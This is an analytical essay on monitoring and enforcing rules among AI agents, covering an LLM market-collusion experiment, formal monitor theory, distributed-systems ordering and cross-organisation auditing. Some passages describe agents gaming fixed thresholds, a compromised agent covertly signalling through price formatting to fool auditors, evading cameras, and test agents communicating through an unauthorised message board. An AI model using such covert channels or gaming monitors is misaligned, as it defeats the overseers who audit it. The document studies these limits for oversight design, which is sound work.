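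The two alternatives also received different amounts of preparation. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues screened several versions of the institution in pilot runs, kept the ones that best reduced severe market division, and fixed the final version before collecting the reported data. Using new runs guards against reporting a lucky pilot result. But they describe no similar search for the most effective wording of the prohibition, so the experiment compares a tuned institution with one untuned text and is weak evidence against written rules in general.

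### What the measures leave out

The experiment scores the institution on specialisation and concentration, which are also two of the patterns that can lead to a fine. A firm that learned only to keep its numbers below the thresholds would therefore count as a success for the institution. The paper acknowledges that firms may game fixed thresholds. The conditions for regaining good standing are also looser than the scale of collusion. One requires a product's concentration index to be no higher than 0.65, which is 21 per cent above the competitive level of about 0.54. The scale counts anything more than 15 per cent above that level as moderate collusion.

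It is also unclear how much the ungoverned firms gained from dividing the market, because the paper does not state how many rounds its runs lasted. The firms' combined profit averaged 79,829 dollars a run. Two competing firms would together earn about 2,889 dollars a round, so they would take roughly 28 rounds to make the same amount. If the runs lasted 25 rounds, the ungoverned firms earned more than competing firms would have. If the runs lasted 30 rounds, they earned less, and if the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in the original experiment, they earned little more than half as much. The paper's measure of excess profit doesn't resolve this, since its values match the result of dividing a whole run's profit by the competitive profit of a single round.

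Lin and colleagues had often observed firms specialising but producing too much, which could push profits below the competitive level. If that happened here, customers would have lost little from the ungoverned firms' behaviour. Profits under the institution were lower still, at 66,815 dollars. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute this partly to less collusion and partly to the fines, but do not separate the two effects. They also do not report prices or total output, which would show directly whether customers benefited.

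The step from evidence to responsibility is weaker than the steps before and after it. The manifest requires each firm to choose its quantities independently, but the Oracle can't observe how a firm chose, so it infers a violation from the pattern of output. A firm could produce the same pattern without coordinating, for example by giving up a product because its rival had flooded the market with it. In one published notice, from round 25 of a GPT-5 Mini run, firm 2 is "penalised" at 100 per cent of its profits while firm 1 is "clear". Penalising only firm 2 is hard to justify either way, because dividing the market would have involved both firms and specialising alone would not have been collusion. This matters less for a fine meant only to change incentives than for one meant to punish wrongdoing, but firms have less reason to join a market that fines them for their rivals' choices.

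### Two firms in full view

No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment. The theory behind it appears in a companion paper by the same nine authors, also called *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026). It argues that training and written instructions cannot guarantee how capable agents behave, so designers should make compliance the most rewarding option. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (Osmond, 2026) applies the framework to law and financial regulation and argues for its use, but does not test whether it works.

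The Oracle has a global view of a market with only two firms, and it reads each firm's output of every product in every round. The experiment therefore doesn't answer the objection that an institution can't enforce its rules without such a view. It does show an institution changing agents' behaviour without reading their private notes or reasoning. The Oracle uses market results alone, and the institution influences the firms only through sanctions, credits and the notices it adds to their prompts.

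Osmond repeats the framework's claim that this approach scales well. Checking N agents one by one and in pairs means examining N(N − 1)/2 relationships, while an institution needs to check its graph only once and do monitoring that grows in proportion to N. The claim holds for a measure such as the concentration index, to which each new firm adds one number. It is less convincing for collusion among a few firms in a large market. In a market of 50 firms, three could coordinate their output without making the whole market look concentrated, and finding them would mean comparing groups of firms. Osmond also concedes that institutional oversight faces structural limits in decentralised finance, where financial services run as programs on shared ledgers without a central operator.

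Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge some of the missing conditions. Firms in their market cannot enter or leave, so none can abandon a bad record and return under a new name. Firms also cannot talk to each other or sign contracts. The researchers suggest that the next tests use markets with three or more firms and open communication between them.

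## What a monitor has to see

The Oracle in the market experiment had a global view, but whether it needed one depends on the norm. A monitor, the component or agent that observes behaviour and reports violations, can check some norms by watching a single agent, while others require information about every agent. The objection's first claim, that supervision by an institution needs a global view, therefore has to be tested separately for each norm.

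### Norms and monitors as sets of histories

*Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) drops the assumption, common in earlier research, that monitors observe everything. It models a system as a set of possible states and the steps between them. A history is one complete path through the model, and R is the set of all possible histories. A norm N is a subset of R. Histories in N comply with the norm, and all others violate it.

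A monitor is a function m. For each history r, m(r) is the set of histories that fit what the monitor would record if r took place. An ideal monitor leaves only the true history open, so m(r) = {r}. A monitor that records nothing leaves every history open, so m(r) = R. For any monitor in between, there are three possible results:

- If every history in m(r) violates the norm, the monitor reports a violation.
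- If every history in m(r) complies, it reports compliance.
- If m(r) contains some of each, it cannot give a verdict.

Bulling and colleagues call a monitor sound if it reports only real violations, complete if it reports all of them, and sufficient if it does both. Limited sight alone never causes a false alarm. A report of a violation requires every candidate history to violate the norm, so the report must be correct as long as the true history is among the candidates. A false alarm takes a fault, such as a noisy camera that rules out what really happened. Limited sight does cause missed violations, because one compliant candidate is enough to prevent a report. A monitor that never rules out the truth therefore detects every violation without false alarms exactly when no violating history looks like a compliant one:

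for every r outside N, m(r) ∩ N = ∅

Bulling and colleagues prove several equivalent forms of this condition for norms and monitors written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds always, eventually or at the next step. A monitor can meet the condition without being ideal, because confusing two histories does no harm if both comply with the norm or both violate it.

### Three farms and one limit

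Suppose three farms pump water from the same river, each with a software agent controlling its pump. Together the farms may draw at most 10 units a day. One day they draw 4, 3 and 5 units, a total of 12. Each farm has an observer who reads only that farm's meter.

The first observer records 4 units and the second records 3. Both readings are consistent with permitted draws of 4, 3 and 3. The third observer records 5, which is consistent with permitted draws of 2, 3 and 5. None of them can report a violation alone. Two observers who compare readings can't either, because even the first and third can account for only 9 units, and the second farm may have drawn just 1. Detecting a violation of this norm on this day requires information about every farm.

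But the information doesn't have to be detailed. A downstream gauge that measured only the total would reveal the violation without a global view of how much each farm drew and when.

The institution can't tell from that number whom to fine. The three meters aren't enough either, because the rule gives no farm its own share. If the institution added a rule fining the farm whose pumping takes the total past 10, it would also need to know the order in which the farms pumped. If each farm pumped once, one after another, the last one that day took the total past the limit, and any of the three could have been last.

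The institution could instead set quotas of 3, 3 and 4 units. Each observer can check one quota without the others, and if all three farms obey, the total cannot exceed 10. On the day in question, the first and third observers would each report an excess of one unit, so the quotas also show which farms are responsible. But they forbid draws of 5, 2 and 2, which the original rule allows because they total only 9.

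This loss can be large. In whole units, 286 combinations of draws comply with the shared limit, but the quotas permit only 80 of them. No other whole-unit quotas that guarantee the limit would permit more. The count treats all combinations as equally useful, which they are not, but under the quotas a farm with thirsty crops would still have to leave water in the river when its neighbours needed little. The farms could avoid this by trading quotas, but the observers would then have to learn of every trade.

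A quota is a norm about one agent's conduct, while the shared limit is a norm about the combined conduct of several agents. The formal condition distinguishes them by whether a monitor can ignore some agents. It can ignore an agent if no change in that agent's conduct alone could turn a compliant history into a violating one. An observer checking the third farm's quota can therefore ignore the other two farms, but an observer checking the shared limit can't exclude any farm in advance, because a change in any one farm's conduct could break the limit.

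The distinction explains why AMELI's governors, which work only from their own agent's messages, cannot apply every norm. In *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, Criado, Argente and colleagues point to the same limitation in Moses, a toolkit that also gives each agent its own controller. Such a controller could enforce a farm's quota, but it could enforce the shared limit only if the farms reported their draws to one another.

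### Putting partial views together

Several monitors can do together what none can do alone. Bulling and colleagues define the combination of two monitors as the histories that both leave open:

(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(r) = m₁(r) ∩ m₂(r)

If the three farm observers combine their readings, the only history that fits them all is 4, 3 and 5. This assumes that they report honestly to one another.

Their minimal example has two facts and a norm that requires exactly one of them to be true. A monitor that observes only one fact can never report a violation, but two monitors, one for each fact, can together report every violation. A single monitor can be insufficient even if what it records depends on both facts. If it records only whether both hold, it cannot distinguish a history in which one fact holds, which complies with the norm, from a history in which neither does, which violates it.

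In a larger example, two cars approach a bottleneck in the road from opposite ends. If both are waiting, the car from the right goes first, and the two must never be in the bottleneck together. One monitor checks whether the right-hand car is through by the time the left-hand car is. It catches a left-hand car that pushes in and gets through first, but misses two cars that enter and leave together. Bulling and colleagues then combine three monitors. As the left-hand car enters, one checks whether the right-hand car is waiting, another whether it is also entering, and the third whether it is already crossing. Together they detect every violation, although they don't record how long either car waited or what happened afterwards.

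A designer can in principle check in advance whether a given set of monitors is sufficient, or whether a sufficient set can be chosen from those available. Bulling and colleagues prove that both problems are PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve them with memory that grows moderately with the size of the model and the formulas, but all known methods can take exponentially long. Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi add a budget in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*. Each monitor covers part of the system at a certain cost, and the designer must choose which ones to install.

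### Replacing a norm that nobody can check

When better monitoring would take too many resources, the designer can change the norm to suit the monitor. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) gives a method. In its framework, a norm has a condition that activates it, conduct that it requires or prohibits, and a deadline. A monitor is a list of yes-or-no questions about the current state of the system. It can check a norm perfectly if its questions are enough to express all three parts.

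The main example is a speed limit of 60 miles an hour on a stretch of ring road where cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. The only camera detects whether a car is going faster than 70, so it catches cars at 80 but cannot distinguish those at 60 from those at 70. The method replaces the limit with one of 70, which the camera can enforce perfectly, but drivers at 70 then go unpunished.

For a prohibition, the method narrows the condition and the prohibited conduct until the monitor's questions can express them, and widens the description of the deadline so that the prohibition ends no later than the original. For an obligation, it narrows the condition and the deadline and widens what counts as fulfilment. These changes make the norm harder to violate, so anyone who violates the replacement has also violated the original. Alechina and colleagues prove that no other replacement misses fewer violations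 without sometimes punishing compliant conduct. The computation can take exponentially long, and they show that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, no method is likely to avoid this.

The same method gives a poor result for the three farms. An observer who reads only one meter can be certain of a violation only if that farm alone draws more than 10 units. The best replacement that never punishes compliant conduct is therefore a limit of 10 units for each farm, which would let the three farms take 30 units in total. Quotas of 3, 3 and 4 would catch every breach of the shared limit but would also punish farms that kept within it. Quotas of 5 each would have both faults, since they permit draws of 5, 5 and 5, which total 15, and forbid draws of 6, 1 and 1, which total only 8.

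Which error is preferable depends on the harm. If the river would otherwise dry up, forbidding some harmless draws may be worth it. Alechina and colleagues want to avoid penalising anyone unfairly, which favours the weaker norm.

They also think agents should know which norms are actually in force, so that they can decide rationally whether to comply. But if the replacement were published, drivers would know they could go up to 70 without being fined. An institution could instead keep 60 as the official limit and fine only drivers it catches above 70, perhaps with occasional random checks by a better camera. Drivers unsure of what the camera can measure might then slow down further.

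Agents can also game a replacement norm, as firms could game the Oracle's thresholds. Alechina and colleagues mention a university rule that lecturers must return feedback to students by a deadline. Software cannot easily judge whether feedback is adequate, but it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text on each part of the work. A lecturer could pass this check by sending every student the same paragraphs.

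### Working out what nobody saw

*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) infers unobserved actions from their effects, without changing the norm or the sensors. Authorities already do this when they detect money laundering and infer the unobserved black-market sales that led to it.

In one example, three robots move between six offices, a to f, along corridors. Each robot moves once per step and must not enter an office that another robot occupied at the start of the step. Robot 1 starts in office a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e. In the first step, robot 1 moves to b, and robots 2 and 3 move to a. Cameras cover only some corridors, and in this step they record only robot 1's move. In the second step, a camera records robot 3 moving from a to b. Robots 2 and 3 have both broken the rule, but a monitor that relies on the recorded moves alone reports nothing.

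The full version of the method searches through combinations of actions:

1. It derives what must have been true before and after the step from the moves on record. Robot 3 left office a in the second step, so it must have been there at the end of the first.
2. It lists every combination of moves by the unobserved robots that is consistent with these facts and with the map. Robot 3 must have moved from e to a, but robot 2 could have moved from d to either a or e, so there are two combinations.
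3. It keeps the moves that appear in every combination and adds them to the record. Only robot 3's move qualifies.
4. It checks the extended record against the norms. Robot 1 was in office a at the start of the step, so robot 3 committed a violation.

The approximate version avoids the combinations:

1. It lists the possible moves of each unobserved robot separately.
2. If a robot has only one possible move, it adds that move to the record and updates the known facts. It then repeats the process, because the new facts may exclude some of the other robots' moves.
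3. If a robot has several possible moves left and the norms forbid all of them, it reports a violation without determining which move the robot made. Offices a and e were both occupied, so robot 2 broke the rule whichever it entered.

Criado and Such call robot 3's violation "identified" and robot 2's "discovered". The difference matters for punishment because robot 3 could have gone to office f, which was empty, while robot 2 had to move and had no permitted move. They say they are detecting violations, not deciding who is responsible. They add that cases like robot 2's can expose a badly designed norm, although an agent may also have put itself in a position where it could not comply.

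Let A be the number of agents, D the number of types of action, and I the largest number of ways to carry out any one type. In the worst case, the full version's work grows as A^(D×I) and the approximate version's as A² × D × I. With 10 agents and D × I equal to 20, the first is 10²⁰ and the second is 2,000. These figures indicate growth, not running time, but they explain why Criado and Such tested the full version only on small problems.

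They tested both versions in simulations with randomly placed corridors and cameras, and robots that chose their moves at random. Each simulation lasted 100 steps, and they repeated it 100 times. The large buildings had 3 to 500 offices and 2 to 250 robots, and the small ones had 3 to 10 offices and 2 to 5 robots. The table gives the share of violations that each monitor detected. For the approximate version, the first number is for identified violations and the second is for discovered ones.

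| Corridors with cameras | Large: recorded moves only | Large: approximate | Small: recorded moves only | Small: full | Small: approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 + 9% | 16% | 32% | 32 + 6% |
| 40% | 31% | 40 + 12% | 32% | 68% | 67 + 5% |
| 60% | 55% | 71 + 10% | 56% | 88% | 88 + 3% |
| 80% | 78% | 91 + 4% | 76% | 99% | 99 + 0% |

In the small buildings, the approximate version did about as well as the full one with far less computation. The gap between them was wider in a second set of simulations, which used randomly generated actions and norms, including obligations and actions that depended on one another. With 40 per cent of actions observed and at most five agents, monitors using only recorded actions detected 32 per cent of violations, compared with 45 per cent for the approximate version and 56 per cent for the full version. In larger scenarios, which had up to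 500 agents according to the published results, the approximate version identified 62 per cent of violations and discovered another 6 per cent, compared with 35 per cent from recorded actions alone. These monitors could always detect when an agent had done nothing, so even those with no other observations had some information.

Inference works best when agents have few options. In large buildings with as few corridors as offices, the approximate version identified 98 per cent of violations, compared with 51 per cent from the cameras alone. With corridors between all the offices, it identified 49 per cent and discovered 7 per cent, compared with 42 per cent from the cameras alone. Agents that trade or exchange messages over an open network usually have many possible actions, so an institution could probably expect something closer to the smaller improvement there.

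The method also depends on an accurate model of the world. Criado and Such assume that actions have predictable effects and that only the agents' actions change anything. If a robot could wait, robot 2 might have stayed in office d, and the accusation against it would be unfounded.

No robot in the simulations tried to avoid detection. A robot that knew where the cameras were could choose moves that always left an innocent explanation open. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, calls this condition opacity and discusses it as a way to protect secrets. Opacity means that an outside observer cannot infer the secret behaviour from what is visible.

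Some violations leave no trace inside the institution. Criado and colleagues describe mWater, an electronic market for water rights based on Spanish regulations. The parties to a transfer must register it within fifteen days, but the registration process starts only if they apply. If they don't, the records don't show that the seller has transferred the right. The designers built mWater with the same family of software as AMELI, so the institution handles every message inside the market, but it still misses this violation. Even a central observer, then, may not have a global view. Criado and colleagues propose a grievance procedure that lets water users bring conflicts to the institution. This uses what the affected people know, but violations go unpunished if nobody notices them or cares enough to report them.

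### Rules that no amount of watching can settle

The histories in Bulling and colleagues' framework are infinite, but a working monitor has only the events so far. For example, a market where new orders keep arriving might have a rule that every order must eventually lead to a delivery. A finite record cannot establish a violation, even if it covers every agent, because an outstanding order may still lead to a delivery. It cannot establish compliance either, because a future order may never lead to one.

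Researchers in runtime verification, the study of how to check programs while they run, call a rule monitorable if observation can settle it in finite time. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) compares several versions of this definition using a rule that an event must happen either at the next step or infinitely often. The monitor can confirm compliance at once if the event happens at the next step, but otherwise no later observation can settle the matter. The rule is therefore monitorable after some beginnings but not others, and a weaker definition covers rules that are worth monitoring despite this limitation.

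A deadline removes the problem. If sellers must deliver within three days, a monitor that has the full record of a seller's deliveries can report a violation on the fourth day. Researchers have only recently worked out in general which rules with time limits are monitorable, and *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) dates the first results to 2025.

Even when obligations have deadlines, monitoring them takes more observation than monitoring prohibitions. One sighting of a forbidden act proves a violation, but proving that an agent failed to act requires a complete record of what it did, at least where the required act could have taken place. In Criado and Such's method, the monitor reports a breach of an obligation from its record only when it knows what every agent did at that step. For a duty that falls on one named agent, knowing what that agent did would be enough.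 Every payment message has to pass through a governor, so the governor's record of payments is complete, and a timeout recorded there can prove that a buyer didn't pay.

Some rules compare histories with one another. For example, a rule might require a lending agent to give an applicant the same answer it would have given had the applicant been of the other sex. One history can't show a breach of this rule, because the breach is a difference between two histories. Researchers call such rules hyperproperties, and the definition of a norm as a set of histories doesn't cover them. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) proves that a large class of hyperproperties is monitorable, namely those that must hold for all combinations of histories and that some finite set of observations could refute. To check the lending rule this way, a monitor would need records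 of comparable applications or the ability to run test cases.

Two further papers study monitors that are themselves spread across a system. *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (2025) characterises which properties these monitors can decide when they run at unpredictable speeds and some crash. In *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock*, Koll and Abbas (2026) consider devices whose clocks drift apart and compute every combination of local times at which a requirement could hold.

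### Which norms need a global view

The first claim is not true of all supervision. How much a monitor must observe depends on what the norm is about, and so do the consequences of observing less.

| Subject of the norm | Example | What the monitor needs | Price of observing less |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's conduct | A farm keeps to its quota | That agent's relevant actions | Some violations go unreported |
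| Dealings between a few agents | A buyer pays within three days of delivery | The relevant actions of the parties and their timing | Disputes that nobody can settle |
| A total over all agents | Three farms draw at most 10 units | The total | Excess draws go unreported, or quotas forbid harmless ones |
| The order of actions across all agents | The farm that takes the total past 10 pays | Every draw and its place in the order | The wrong farm may pay |

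An institution may have thousands of norms about single agents and pairs without any component that sees more than one agent or pair. The number of observers grows with the number of agents, but each observer still needs to see only its own agent or pair. An observer that detects a violation can report it without consulting the others.

Only the norms in the last row need the global view that the objection describes, and they are common in markets. To check whether an auctioneer sold to the highest bidder, a monitor needs to know all the bids, and their order if two are equal. To check whether a buyer could still take the last box of fish, it needs to know whether anyone had taken it first. A designer can sometimes avoid such a norm by dividing the goods in advance, as the quotas divide the water. An auctioneer selling a single painting can't do this and needs some way to establish which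 bid came first.

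## Why no one sees the whole of a decentralised system

Some norms do need a global view, but the definition of decentralisation does not establish the objection's second claim, that no observer of a decentralised system can have one. In *Peer Pressure as a Driver of Adaptation in Agent Societies*, Carr, Pitt and Artikis call a system decentralised when it has no central mechanism for knowledge or control and no agent "is guaranteed to have full knowledge of the entire system". An agent might still have that knowledge without the guarantee. In their simulation, fifteen agents share a bank of resources and vote on who may draw from it. The votes are public, so any agent present can see how all the others voted, and it misses only what happens while it is away. If nobody can see the whole of a decentralised system, the reason must be more specific: the time that messages take, the load on the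 observer, the kind of knowledge involved or the agents' separate owners.

### Which of two events came first

Agents on different machines learn of one another's actions only through messages, and messages take time. Leslie Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), worked out how much of the order of events such a system can establish without trusting any clock. He defined "happened before" by three rules:

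- If one agent does a and then b, a happened before b.
- If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, a happened before b.
- If a happened before b, and b happened before c, then a happened before c.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, which means that neither can have influenced the other. For example, if two agents each place a bid and no chain of messages leads from either bid to the other, the bids are concurrent, and an investigator cannot tell from the message logs which came first.

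A judge can apply some rules using this partial order alone. *Governing Agents on the Web* (Charpenay, Baldoni and colleagues, 2023) discusses a system for allocating donated organs, in which a hospital's agent must not accept an organ if another hospital has already offered a better match. Suppose one hospital sends a better offer at noon, and a second later, before that offer arrives, the receiving hospital accepts a worse one. The better offer came first by the clock, but in Lamport's order, sending it and accepting the worse organ are concurrent. This matches the sensible verdict that the receiving hospital did nothing wrong.

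Other rules depend on real time. Suppose North farm and South farm share a power line that can run only one pump at a time, and each farm's agent logs its own pump. North's log shows its pump running from 10:00:00 to 10:05:00, and South's shows its pump running from 10:04:58 to 10:10:00. According to the logs, the pumps overlapped for two seconds. But if the farms' clocks can be up to three seconds apart, South's clock may have been three seconds slow. In that case, South's pump started one second after North's stopped, and nobody broke the rule.

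Messages between the farms could show whether their pumps ran at the same time. If North sent a notice after stopping its pump, and South started only after receiving it, the pumps did not overlap. If each farm, while pumping, received a message that the other had sent while pumping, they did overlap. One such message is not enough, because the sender may have stopped pumping while the message was on its way. If the farms exchanged no messages, the two logs cannot show whether the pumps overlapped.

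Even a central scheduler that sees every request can serve them in the wrong order. Lamport describes an agent that sends a request to the scheduler and then a message to a second agent. After receiving the message, the second agent sends its own request, which can reach the scheduler before the first. If the scheduler serves requests as they arrive, it will then serve the second request first.

Lamport's remedy gives each agent a counter, which it advances between its own events. The agent stamps every message with the counter's current value, and the recipient moves its own counter past that stamp. Sorting events by these numbers, with a fixed ranking of the agents to break ties, gives a single order that never contradicts "happened before". But the order of concurrent events is arbitrary, and a different set of counters could reverse it. If an auction house ruled that the lower number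 wins, everyone could agree on the winner, but the auction house still wouldn't know who bid first. A bidder in charge of its own counter might also run it slowly on purpose to get a lower number.

The counters also miss contact outside the system. In another of Lamport's examples, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a request on a second computer. The later request may get the lower number, because neither machine has any record of the call. The caller could pass on the first request's number so that the second gets a higher one. Otherwise the system needs real clocks, and Lamport calculated how closely ordinary ones can agree if they correct themselves from the times stamped on messages:

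ε ≈ d(2κτ + ξ)

Here ε is the largest difference between any two clocks, and d is the largest number of links a message must cross between two machines. Each clock's rate is wrong by at most κ, which is about one part in a million for a quartz clock. Every link carries a message at least once every τ seconds, and ξ is the unpredictable part of the delivery time. With three links, a message a minute and an unpredictable delay of 10 milliseconds, the clocks stay within about 30 milliseconds of one another. Almost all of that difference comes from the unpredictable delay.

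With clocks that close, a two-second overlap in the farms' logs would be conclusive. Some uncertainty will remain as long as message delivery times vary, though spending more can reduce it. It hardly matters for a rule that gives a seller three days to deliver.

### A consistent picture that may never have existed

A global view requires knowing the state of all the agents as well as the order of events. An observer who reads the agents' states at different moments can get the wrong total. Suppose agent A has 100 euros, agent B has none, and A pays B the full amount. An observer who reads A's balance before the payment and B's balance after it counts 200 euros. An observer who reads B's balance before the money arrives and A's after it has left counts zero.

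Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), gave a procedure that avoids these errors without a shared clock and without stopping the system. It assumes that every channel delivers all its messages and keeps them in order. The agents send one another a special message, called a marker, which has no effect on their business:

1. Any agent can begin. It records its own state, then sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels before sending anything else there.
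2. An agent that receives a marker for the first time records its own state and records the channel that brought the marker as empty. It then sends markers on all its own outgoing channels, again before any other message.
3. When a marker arrives on another channel, the agent records the messages that came in on that channel after it recorded its own state and before the marker. These were in transit.
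4. Once a marker has arrived on every channel, the agents pass on their records, and whoever wants the snapshot puts them together.

The markers keep the recorded total at 100 euros whether A records its balance before or after paying. If A records its 100 euros first, the marker travels ahead of the payment, so B records its balance before the money arrives. If A pays first, the payment travels ahead of the marker, and B counts the money either in its own balance or as in transit.

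The result is consistent, but the system may never have been in the state it shows. Suppose North farm records that its pump is running, sends its marker and then switches the pump off. South farm switches its own pump on before the marker arrives, and when it does, South records that its pump is running. The snapshot shows both pumps running, although the farms took turns, so an institution would be wrong to fine them for pumping at the same time. Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could have passed through the recorded state on its way from its state when the procedure began to its state when the procedure ended.

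That guarantee is enough to detect what they call stable properties, which remain true once they have become true. One example is a deadlock, in which every process is waiting for another. A breach of the three farms' shared limit of 10 units a day is also stable, because the total drawn in a day can only rise. If a snapshot shows more than 10 units, the farms have broken the limit by the time the procedure ends. If it shows 10 or less, the observer knows only that they had not broken it when the procedure began. A breach of the power line rule is not stable, because an overlap can begin and end between two snapshots.

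A designer can rewrite such a rule so that it depends on messages instead of simultaneous states. North and South could pass a single permit back and forth, and each farm may pump only while it holds the permit. An observer who sees only South's pump and South's messages can then catch South pumping without the permit, regardless of what the clocks show. However, the line stands idle while the permit is in transit, and neither farm can pump if the permit's holder goes offline.

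Chandy and Lamport's algorithm also relies on every process to cooperate, since each records its own state and nobody checks the record. That is a reasonable assumption for the parts of one computer system, but a poor one for agents under suspicion, which have a motive to record a false state.

### The load on one collector, and its failure

An alternative is to copy every message to a central collector. The collector's load depends on how many agents there are and how many others each one talks to. If each agent sends ten messages a minute, 100 agents produce 1,000 a minute and 1,000 agents produce 10,000. If each agent instead sends one message a minute to every other agent, the total for n agents is n(n − 1), which is 9,900 for 100 agents and 999,000 for 1,000. The number of markers in a snapshot grows the same way when every agent has a channel to every other.

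This obstacle is purely a limit on computing power. An institution can buy more machines and ignore messages that none of its rules concern. The work per message also depends on the check. Comparing a bid with a minimum price takes very little computation, while searching free text for a hidden agreement takes much more and may still fail.

A collector can also stop working. In an institution that blocks forbidden actions, every action then has to wait, and the market closes. If the institution only responds to violations, trade can continue, but violations during the failure leave no record. A backup machine deals with most crashes, but not with a corrupt collector, which can delete records of violations or invent false ones. If the collector holds the only record, the accused has no other record to dispute it with. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what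 language-model agents do, concludes that the published descriptions of these systems do not show that anyone could detect tampering with the records.

Removing the collector can still leave a system that stops when any one part fails. Lamport showed that processes can coordinate with no central scheduler or store if each keeps its own copy of the shared state and applies everyone's commands in the order of their numbers. But a process can apply a command only after it has received all the earlier ones, so a single failed process halts all the others. If 1,000 agents are each online 99.9 per cent of the time and fail independently, all of them are online together only about 37 per cent of the time. Lamport left this problem to other work, and later methods tolerate some failures.

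### What the supervisor does not need to know

Hayek (1945) made a much older argument, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, that no central body could know enough even if its equipment worked perfectly. He was arguing against central planning of the economy. Planners who had all the relevant facts would face only a problem of logic, he wrote, but nobody ever has them all. Much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper earns a living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing of short-lived opportunities. Statistics lose such knowledge because they lump together items that differ in location and quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the people who have the knowledge must make the decisions.

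If this applied to supervision, it would be an obstacle that faster networks could not remove. But a supervisor has a smaller task than a planner. A planner has to find the best use for every ship, while a supervisor only has to find out whether anybody broke a rule, and for this it needs only the facts that its rules mention. To check that a shipper delivered by Friday, it needs the delivery date but doesn't need to know about the half-empty steamer that made the low price possible.

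Hayek's account of markets supports this reply. When tin becomes scarce, its users see the higher price and use less, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or a new use has appeared. He argued that the market works as a whole, without anyone surveying all of it, because people's "limited individual fields of vision sufficiently overlap". If thousands of strangers can adjust to a shortage with so little information, coordination does not in general require a global view. The parallel is limited, however, because Hayek was explaining how people adapt to change, not how they catch cheats, and a price does not show which trader manipulated it.

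His argument also holds wherever a rule depends on local circumstances. A duty to take reasonable care, or to deliver fish of good quality, depends on facts that only someone on the spot may be able to judge. So does the decision to excuse a violation. When Mary's solar panel failed, John waived the sanction because he had dealt with her before, and no message in the energy market contained that experience. Making rules can also require local knowledge. The quotas of 3, 3 and 4 units made the farms easy to monitor, but setting them well required knowing whose crops would need the water. An institution that divides a shared limit into quotas to simplify monitoring therefore takes on a small part of the planner's problem.

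### Agents with different owners

The remaining obstacle arises when each firm keeps its own records and no outsider has a right to see them. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) study language-model agents from different organisations that work together in *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*. They argue that existing defences assume a common authority that can log every message in one place or replay the traffic. Separate organisations may have no such authority, and privacy rules or contracts may forbid them to share full logs.

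In one scenario, a company's compromised purchasing agent signals to another company's inventory agent through the way it writes prices. When it writes 12.450 instead of 12.45, the inventory agent overstates how much stock it needs, which benefits an outside supplier. Every message passes the format checks. One company's auditor can see the prices and the other's can see the stock levels, but neither can connect the two. In another scenario, a compromised financial agent slightly alters a revenue forecast, and a trading agent at a different firm makes a large trade based on it. The trading firm's auditors can't trace the altered figure back to its source.

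These scenarios are constructed, so they show how supervision could fail but not how often it does. In both, the evidence exists but the auditors lack access to it. They could get access through a court, a regulator or a contract. The obstacle is therefore law and consent, and it would remain even if computing were free.

Ko and colleagues' proposals show how hard it is to do without a combined record. They suggest measuring traceability by sampling the agents' outputs and counting how many of them a program can trace through the whole chain of causes in a database. If the agents belonged to several firms, the program would need logs that the firms may not be allowed to share. They also propose training agents to leave hidden signatures in their text, so that an investigator can tell which agent wrote which part, but acknowledge that a later agent might destroy the signatures by rephrasing.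 Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, whose Oracle read every firm's output, cite these limits and conclude that designers should find ways to preserve a record of where information came from without assuming that everyone shares full logs.

Privacy protections can leave no independent party able to confirm what a system produced. Ko and colleagues imagine a patient, Alice, who sends encrypted scans to a chain of medical agents from several vendors. The agents work on the encrypted data without reading it and return a prescription that only Alice can decrypt. If she changes the dose before sending it to a pharmacy, the pharmacist cannot tell, and the vendors cannot confirm the original prescription because they never saw it. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a result is genuine without exposing the data behind it, but Ko and colleagues judged the methods available in 2025 too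 slow for real-time use.

Records can be incomplete even when one organisation owns all the agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes three agents that each log their decisions in their own database. The first agent's decision becomes the second's input, and the second's becomes the third's, but no log records these links, so an investigator cannot reconstruct the whole decision. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments, though the survey may not be representative. An organisation can fix its own records without an outsider's permission by having each agent attach a task's identifier to everything it passes on.

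When agents belong to different firms, how much access the firms need to negotiate depends on the rules being enforced. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent's trace as the record of its inputs, intermediate reasoning, tool use and observations, and a system trace as all the agents' traces together with the messages between them. A firm has good reason to keep its agent's reasoning from a rival, since it might reveal the highest price the firm would pay. But enforcing a rule about late delivery does not require that reasoning, and two firms could disclose only the order and the delivery record. Collusion is harder to police because investigators may not know in advance which details matter, and few people would think to ask for the number of decimal places in a price.

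Shared logs also cover only the channels that somebody records. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported in August that agents meant to be isolated from one another in a test had communicated through an unauthorised message board.

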